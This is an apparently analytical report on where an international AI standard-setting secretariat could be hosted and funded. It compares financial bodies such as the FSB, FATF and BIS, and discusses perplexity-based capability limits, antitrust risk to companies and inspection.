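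The network of AI institutes has the most in common with the Basel Committee. Both bring together specialised public authorities that can apply what they agree on in their own work, and neither needed a treaty. But the network has no equivalent of the Committee's secretariat at the BIS. It relies on whichever member volunteers to coordinate it, and its priorities may change when the coordinator changes.

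The Safety Report and the UN panel are harder to compare with the Basel Committee, the FSB and the FATF because they bring together experts to write reports, not authorities to agree rules. Their independence depends mainly on who appoints the experts and who controls the text. A standard-setter could use either as a source of evidence, but if it copied their structure, it would leave out the officials who have to put its standards into practice.

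No AI body has both its own legal personality and a host that pays nearly all its costs, as the FSB does. The Safety Report comes closest on funding, but its main funder is a single government, and the report's evidence may reflect badly on that government's AI policy.

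## Possible hosts for an international AI standard-setter

Researchers, company leaders and officials have proposed several bodies that would set rules for AI, often modeled on financial bodies. Most of the proposals describe the body's work in far more detail than its staffing, funding or legal position in a lawsuit.

### Proposals that borrow from finance

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager et al., 2023) proposed an International AI Organization that would certify countries instead of companies or AI systems. A country would pass if its own regulators enforced agreed minimum standards. Other governments could then ban imports that rely on AI from uncertified countries and stop exporting specialised chips to those countries.

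Their models included the FATF and the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. The UN agencies are treaty organisations with their own staff, while the FATF relies on the OECD for most of its staff. The case for certifying countries does not depend on which arrangement governments choose.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Lewis Ho, Trager and colleagues, 2023) describes four possible bodies. One would build expert consensus, another would set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a third would widen access to advanced AI, and a fourth would do safety research. The paper concentrates on what each could achieve rather than who would host it, but the four would need different things from a host. A small office could support the experts, while a research project would need a lot of computing power and expensive engineers.

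In *The AI power paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the company Inflection AI, proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board" modelled on the FSB. It would pool the expertise of national regulators and standard-setters to prevent or respond to AI-related crises. It would work alongside a scientific panel and an arrangement between the United States and China to stop dangerous systems from spreading. They named no host, legal form or budget for the board.

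If someone uploaded an extremely dangerous AI model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The FSB, a Swiss association whose policy decisions have no legal force, could not give such an order, so the board would need a treaty, or members that had already passed laws giving effect to its requests. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted AI companies to sign international agreements, with states keeping a final veto, whereas no bank has a seat in the FSB.

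The most prominent plan of 2026 starts with a national body. In July, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA polices US stockbrokers; the industry funds it and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The AI body's board would include independent technical experts and open-source representatives. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* that AI companies would pay for the body, which would vet their models before release and could coordinate a slowdown across the industry.

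This plan provides for oversight, but existing law limits the choice of overseer. According to Fortune (2026), the SEC is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. A securities regulator might therefore end up supervising tests for biological weapons risks. The Trump administration circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that work on it stopped.

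A US body could still influence other countries by developing tests that their regulators copy. But in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy expect allies in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept an American, industry-funded body as the judge of international standards. China would presumably be even more reluctant.

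### Five possible hosts

A useful standard-setter would need both the United States and China as members, because companies in those two countries build most of the strongest AI systems. Its host does not need both. China has belonged to the FATF, which the OECD hosts, since 2007 without joining the OECD. Both countries also belong to the FSB and the Basel Committee.

The OECD could therefore host an AI body that included China. It has offices, immunities and staff who understand AI policy. But China would have no vote on the OECD's staff rules or security policies, and it now has its own organisation in Shanghai. The OECD also has a large AI programme, and a new body could merge with it, as GPAI did. A written agreement could reduce that risk by giving the body its own budget and requiring its members' consent to any merger.

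Both countries belong to the UN and to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency in Geneva that sets technical standards for telecommunications. The ITU already works with companies, which can join its technical work for a fee. Its member states choose how much to contribute from a scale of classes, which suits governments but makes the ITU's income harder to predict. The main difficulty with either host is political. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. Washington might object less to a body limited to measurement, but a link to the UN would probably count against it.

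The BIS has the money, and both the US Federal Reserve and the People's Bank of China are members. The obstacle is its purpose, which is to help central banks cooperate and to carry out financial operations. The host country agreement between the BIS and the United Kingdom, which covers an innovation centre in London, grants the bank immunity only for its official activities, defined as those under its statutes or appropriate to the purposes set out there. That would easily cover a study of how banks use AI, but probably not a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, so a claimant could argue that the immunity did not apply to such a test.

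A national institute such as the UK's AI Security Institute already has the staff and secure facilities to test advanced models, so it could start work almost immediately. But other governments would have no control over its budget, hiring or storage of sensitive information, and the country that ran it would be setting rules for its own companies as well as everyone else's. China is unlikely to send sensitive information to a British or American government office, and Britain and the United States are just as unlikely to send theirs to a Chinese one.

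The remaining option is a new association that gets its immunities directly from the country where it is based. Its members could design it for AI from the start, but it would begin with no staff, money or reputation. Switzerland's *Host State Act* makes wide international recognition one of the conditions for granting immunities, so the association might need an established organization to host it for its first few years.

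The BIS agreement with Britain shows what a new association could ask for. It protects the bank's archives, including computer programs and electronic data it holds for its work. The bank may use encryption and move data in and out of the country without restriction. Britain must help people who work for the bank's centre in Britain to reach it, whatever their nationality. Secondees and outside experts, including specialists from private firms, have immunity for their official acts.

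An AI secretariat would need most of this, since it would probably borrow engineers from companies and officials from rival governments. It would also need its own rules on conflicts of interest. Without them, an engineer on loan from one AI company could assess a competitor's model while immune from lawsuits.

Even under a generous agreement, Britain, like Switzerland, keeps the right to protect its national security. British officials would probably rely on that right if they believed that a secretariat in London held a dangerous model.

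Immunity in the host state also does not determine whether a body is immune in a US court, where many claims over AI would probably begin. In *Jam v. International Finance Corporation* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that the immunity a US statute gives to international organisations is no wider than that of foreign governments, which can be liable for their commercial activities. The UN has broader protection under its own treaty, but a new association would have to negotiate protection in the United States as well as in its host state.

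| | OECD | UN Secretariat or ITU | BIS | National AI institute | New association |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and China | US belongs; hosted body could admit both | Both belong | Both central banks belong | Only the host government controls it | Members decide |
| Immunity | Established; uncertain for a hosted body's officials | Broad, under UN treaties | Established, within official activities | None in its own courts | Whatever states grant |
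| Money | Fees from the body's members | Member contributions; UN budget under strain | Host's own income, if its Board agrees | One government's budget | Fees, donations or a levy |
| Model information | Protected files; no large testing programme | Protected files; political mistrust | Protected files; little AI testing experience | Secure testing already in place | Must build its own systems |
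| Technical pay | OECD scale, mostly tax-free | UN scale, mostly tax-free | High Basel salaries | Government pay, perhaps with exceptions | Can set its own |
| Ease of exit | Good if the budget and name stay separate | Hard if the body is part of the UN | Hard if the BIS pays for everything | Members can leave; staff and files stay | No host institution, but tied to a host state |

None of these hosts could easily match what AI companies pay experienced researchers. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy consider people who can test advanced systems in a scientifically valid way the scarcest resource, and note that private companies employ more and more of them. Tax-free pay would help a little, but short secondments might help more, because a researcher could spend a year at the secretariat without giving up a career in industry.

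An international secretariat could best protect model information by holding very little of it. Council on Foreign Relations experts warn that a body with access to every leading company's unreleased models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for spies. The secretariat could leave the models with companies and the most sensitive test results with national institutes. It would then need only the test methods and a confidential record of who had passed.

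By these criteria, the OECD is the most practical host for the first few years, provided China accepts it and the agreement keeps the body separate from the OECD's own programme. A new association is better in the long run, because the members could set its pay, security and legal protection together. If China refuses the OECD, Geneva is a more likely compromise than London or Washington, and the members would have to accept a slower start.

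### Why AI has no equivalent of the BIS

The BIS can pay for standard-setters because its banking business doesn't depend on them. Its main customers are also its owners, and many of them supervise banks. The BIS had been open for 44 years when they created the Basel Committee.

AI regulators have nothing like this to build on. They are mostly departments and institutes that spend an annual budget, and they have no large pool of assets that a common institution could invest for them. They share a need for computing power and testing equipment, and a joint computing centre could save them money through bulk buying, but they would still have to pay for it every year.

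An endowment would come closest to the BIS's independence. Donors would give a large sum once, and the secretariat would live on the return:

endowment = yearly cost / yearly rate of spending

A secretariat that costs CHF 16 million a year would need a fund of about CHF 533 million if it spent 3% of the fund each year, or CHF 400 million if it spent 4%. Both figures assume returns high enough to cover the spending and inflation. The BIS's own capital portfolio, converted at 1.1 francs to the SDR, is almost 70 times the larger amount.

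If the body had an endowment, a donor who disliked one of its standards could not take the money back. But governments rarely pay decades of costs in advance, and many of the people rich enough to do so own shares in AI companies. An endowed body might also be hard to close if it stopped being useful. Members could reduce that risk by keeping the power to dissolve it and deciding in advance where the remaining money would go.

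A levy on developers would be easier to raise. If the companies covered together earned $100 billion a year, a levy of 0.02% would bring in $20 million. Many bank supervisors already charge the banks they supervise.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy object to letting AI companies pay for the standards that will govern them. They compare this to the funding of credit-rating agencies, which took money from the companies whose bonds they rated and lost public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. They would accept money only from neutral sources for writing the definitions of "safe" and "tested", but would let industry pay for shared testing tools.

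Credit ratings were a problem partly because a company could take its business to another agency. A compulsory levy with a fixed formula removes that choice, so the comparison is less damaging. Companies paying the levy would still have a reason to lobby for a cheap and undemanding secretariat, and the public might distrust the secretariat however carefully the formula worked. It is sensible to use the levy to pay for equipment and government money to pay for standards.

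The levy would also leave the body more dependent on governments than it appears to be. An international association has no power to tax, so countries would have to collect the money, and most of it would come from the United States and China. Either government could stop passing it on, so the levy would protect the body well against a single company but not against a large member.

The secretariat could instead sell its tests. Its income would then rise with the number of companies that wanted a certificate, so it would again be tempted to please customers. If only governments bought the tests, their payments would in effect be membership fees.

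### A 40-person secretariat under three arrangements

Suppose governments want a secretariat of 40 people to write AI standards and check how members apply them. Its cost can be estimated from the FSB's cost per head for the year to March 2026 or the FATF's for fiscal 2024, assuming a similar mix of staff. For a single government, the estimate uses an invented figure of £150,000 a head, including pensions and office costs. The totals exclude computing power for tests, which could cost more than the staff.

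| | FSB-style | FATF-style | Single government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per head | CHF 400,000 | €211,000 | £150,000 (assumed) |
| Yearly cost | CHF 16.0 million | €8.4 million | £6.0 million |
| Payer | Host, from its own income | Members, under a formula | One country's taxpayers |
| Employer | Host, except for secondees | Host, except for secondees | Government department, except for secondees |
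| Defendant in a lawsuit | Association without assets | No clear legal person; host would claim immunity | The government, in its own courts |
| Who could shut it down | Members by consensus; host by giving a year's notice | Members by consensus; host on whatever terms they agree | One government |

The FSB-style total leaves out free offices and computer services, which might be worth another one to three million francs. An FSB-style arrangement also requires a host with enough income of its own, and the BIS is the only obvious candidate. An endowed foundation could host the body, but it would first have to build a personnel department and obtain immunities.

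The danger of FATF-style hosting is that a large member stops paying. If equal base fees from 30 members raised 20% of the budget and the largest country paid 20% of the rest, that country would owe about €1.4 million in total, or a sixth of the budget. The other 29 members could cover this for about €48,000 each. Losing the cooperation of the country's AI companies would matter far more than losing the money.

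The single-government version is the cheapest in this example and the easiest to sue. Its staff are public servants without international immunity at home, so a developer could ask a domestic court to review their decisions. This gives injured companies a better remedy than they would have against the FSB. But one country's judges could then suspend, at least in that country, a standard that 30 governments had agreed. A new minister could also close the office without asking the other 29 governments.

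If 10 of the 40 staff were engineers who each cost an extra 300,000 in the local currency, every budget would rise by three million, which is 19% of the FSB-style budget, 36% of the FATF-style one and half of the single government's. A host with Basel-style salaries could absorb this most easily, while a government department might have to pay some engineers more than its most senior officials.

### A common measure of capability

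An exchange between OpenAI and Anthropic in late 2026 illustrates the work such a secretariat might do. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published figures on how well the company's models predict text. He proposed that companies use this measure, along with others, to set "common limits". According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), each company would adopt the limits individually and promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

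The measure is called perplexity. A language model reads text in small pieces, called tokens, and gives a probability to each possible next token. The calculation takes the probability it gave to the token that actually came next:

loss = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln(*p*)

perplexity = e^loss

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability the model gives each correct token. If a model gave every correct token a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. A better model gives the correct tokens higher probabilities, so its perplexity is lower.

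OpenAI's figures cover 13 models it has trained since GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the independent evaluator METR, found that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, the annual fall in perplexity went from roughly 2% to 14%.

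OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of material from its own codebase that it had kept out of their training. This works for tracking one company's models over time, but not as a common measure for several companies. Loss depends on how predictable the text is. It also depends on how a model divides the text into tokens, so two companies would have to convert their figures to loss per character or per byte before comparing them. A company that owns the test material could also train on it, even by accident.

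A secretariat could commission material and keep it secret until giving it to every company on the same day. Inspectors from national institutes could watch each company run its model on the material and confirm that it used the right model. The companies would then have seen the material, so the secretariat would need new material for the next round. No model would have to leave its owner's computers, and the secretariat would need to store only a few numbers for each model.

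Choosing a limit is harder because companies' interests differ. A limit on perplexity would first bind the company with the lowest perplexity. That company would prefer a limit it could not reach for years, while a company further behind might want one close to the leader's latest model, so that it had time to catch up. A secretariat that took its figures and drafts from a single company would have trouble persuading the others that the limit was fair.

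Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December by publishing Anthropic's figures and offering to work on shared measures, but he gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so it misses much of what makes them capable. Companies could easily game the limit, and it would encourage them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, where it does not apply.

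Bank regulators have faced this problem. The 1988 Basel agreement gave banks a reason to move into assets whose official risk weights were too low, and the Committee later added a minimum capital ratio that ignores risk weights. An AI standard-setter would similarly need several measures and the ability to revise them, so a permanent secretariat would be more useful than a single negotiated number. An informal body would also suit this work better than a treaty organisation, because an indicator in a treaty might be out of date before enough countries had ratified it.

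### Whether companies or governments should convene the talks

On 30 November, between Pachocki's post and Kaplan's reply, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI called for AI companies to agree on limits. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they wanted safeguards in place before each step up. Their proposal involves an agreement between companies, while Pachocki's has each company adopt a limit by itself, a difference that is important to a competition lawyer.

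The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports that subscribers to AI chatbots sued the four companies on 18 September, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

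US law prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. To prove such an agreement, the subscribers will need to show more than several executives publicly sharing an opinion. A jointly agreed limit on how capable a product may be would be much better evidence, even if the companies had good reasons for it. Separate promises would be safer for the companies, though a court might ask why the limits were identical.

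Publishing the data could cause problems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's admission that the figures give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", though Pachocki judged the need for shared safety measures more urgent. Competition authorities also tend to be wary of rivals exchanging sensitive information, which can help the companies coordinate. A secretariat could reduce these problems by collecting the figures in confidence and announcing only whether each company was within the limit.

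Governments should therefore convene the talks that set limits. Officials could agree on a standard, consult companies on it in public and write it into national law. A company that stayed within the limit would be obeying its regulator. The Basel Committee works in much this way, and banks that hold the required capital are not usually accused of colluding to lend less. Companies could still meet to improve a test or report a security flaw, since neither requires them to agree on what they will sell.

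A government's invitation would not by itself make an agreement legal. On 29 September the White House announced a safety pact with AI companies, but PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) describes a pact that has no penalties and leaves enforcement to the companies. Such a pact may give the companies political cover but no legal duty they could cite in court. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most of the experts who answered opposed a formal antitrust exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for technical work on measurement, but a binding limit needs legislation or a regulator with clear powers.

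Hosting could also complicate such a case. If the secretariat's files were at the BIS or the OECD, claimants, and even a competition authority with a legitimate suspicion, might be unable to obtain them. A US court could still obtain the companies' own copies. It would be better to let the secretariat publish minutes of any meeting with companies than to rely on immunity to protect the talks.

Governments could take over through the G20. The United States and China both belong to it, and it gave the FSB its mandate in 2009. The UK will hold the presidency in 2027 and intends to seek common AI standards before passing dedicated laws at home, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The UK's proposed "Manchester Compact" would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes'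 *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

The G20 has no permanent secretariat to receive those incident reports, so another body would have to do it. The UK could offer its AI Security Institute for a fixed period while governments negotiated with a longer-term host. But Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) stresses that the effort needs both the United States and China, and a British office might make them harder to persuade. A joint secretariat, with staff from several institutes and a published end date, would be easier to accept.

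### Rival members and the need for inspection

Critics can argue that hosting works in finance because the members are alike. Central bankers have similar training, meet often and all lose from a banking crisis. American and Chinese officials see AI partly as a military and economic contest, so each side may suspect that a limit is meant to hold it back. Many countries also have no AI regulator to send.

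China, India, Russia and the United States all joined the FATF, although they disagree about sanctions and much else. The FATF has continued to publish standards since it suspended Russia. But its members have never had to limit a technology that they consider decisive for their security, and a consensus rule in an AI body would let the United States or China block any limit it disliked.

The objection therefore holds for ambitious rules but is weaker for technical ones. Countries that distrust each other can still benefit from measuring AI capability in the same way, just as they can use the same units in an arms treaty. A body that began with measurement and incident reports could find out whether its members could agree on stricter rules.

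Inspection is a bigger difficulty. The International Atomic Energy Agency can send inspectors to nuclear sites because states have signed agreements that let them in. A charter without legal force could not give an AI secretariat the right to enter a data centre. Bremmer and Suleyman also argue that AI governance is only as good as the worst-governed country, company or technology, because one dangerous system could do enormous damage. A bank capital rule makes the financial system safer even if only 70% of jurisdictions adopt it, but with an AI rule, the 30% that don't could matter more than all the others.

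Trager and colleagues' plan partly answers this objection, because the international body would assess national regulators and leave them to inspect companies. The FATF already sends teams to the countries it reviews, with their governments' consent. National law gives domestic inspectors the powers that an informal body lacks. As long as only a few countries have companies able to build the strongest systems, the body would need good regulators there more than it would need universal membership.

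This does not help if a government hides a project or runs it for its own military. An inspector who visits by consent sees only what the government chooses to show, so verifying a limit on secret work would need a treaty that grants access rights and sets some consequence for refusing entry. A hosted body could do useful work on civilian systems before such a treaty existed and pass on its staff and methods afterwards.

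World trade rules developed in roughly this way. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which took effect provisionally in 1948, was a treaty that created no organisation. It borrowed its secretariat from a commission that governments had set up to prepare for a trade organisation that never opened. The arrangement lasted until the World Trade Organization replaced it in 1995, so governments that choose a temporary host for an AI body should expect its terms to last longer than they intend.
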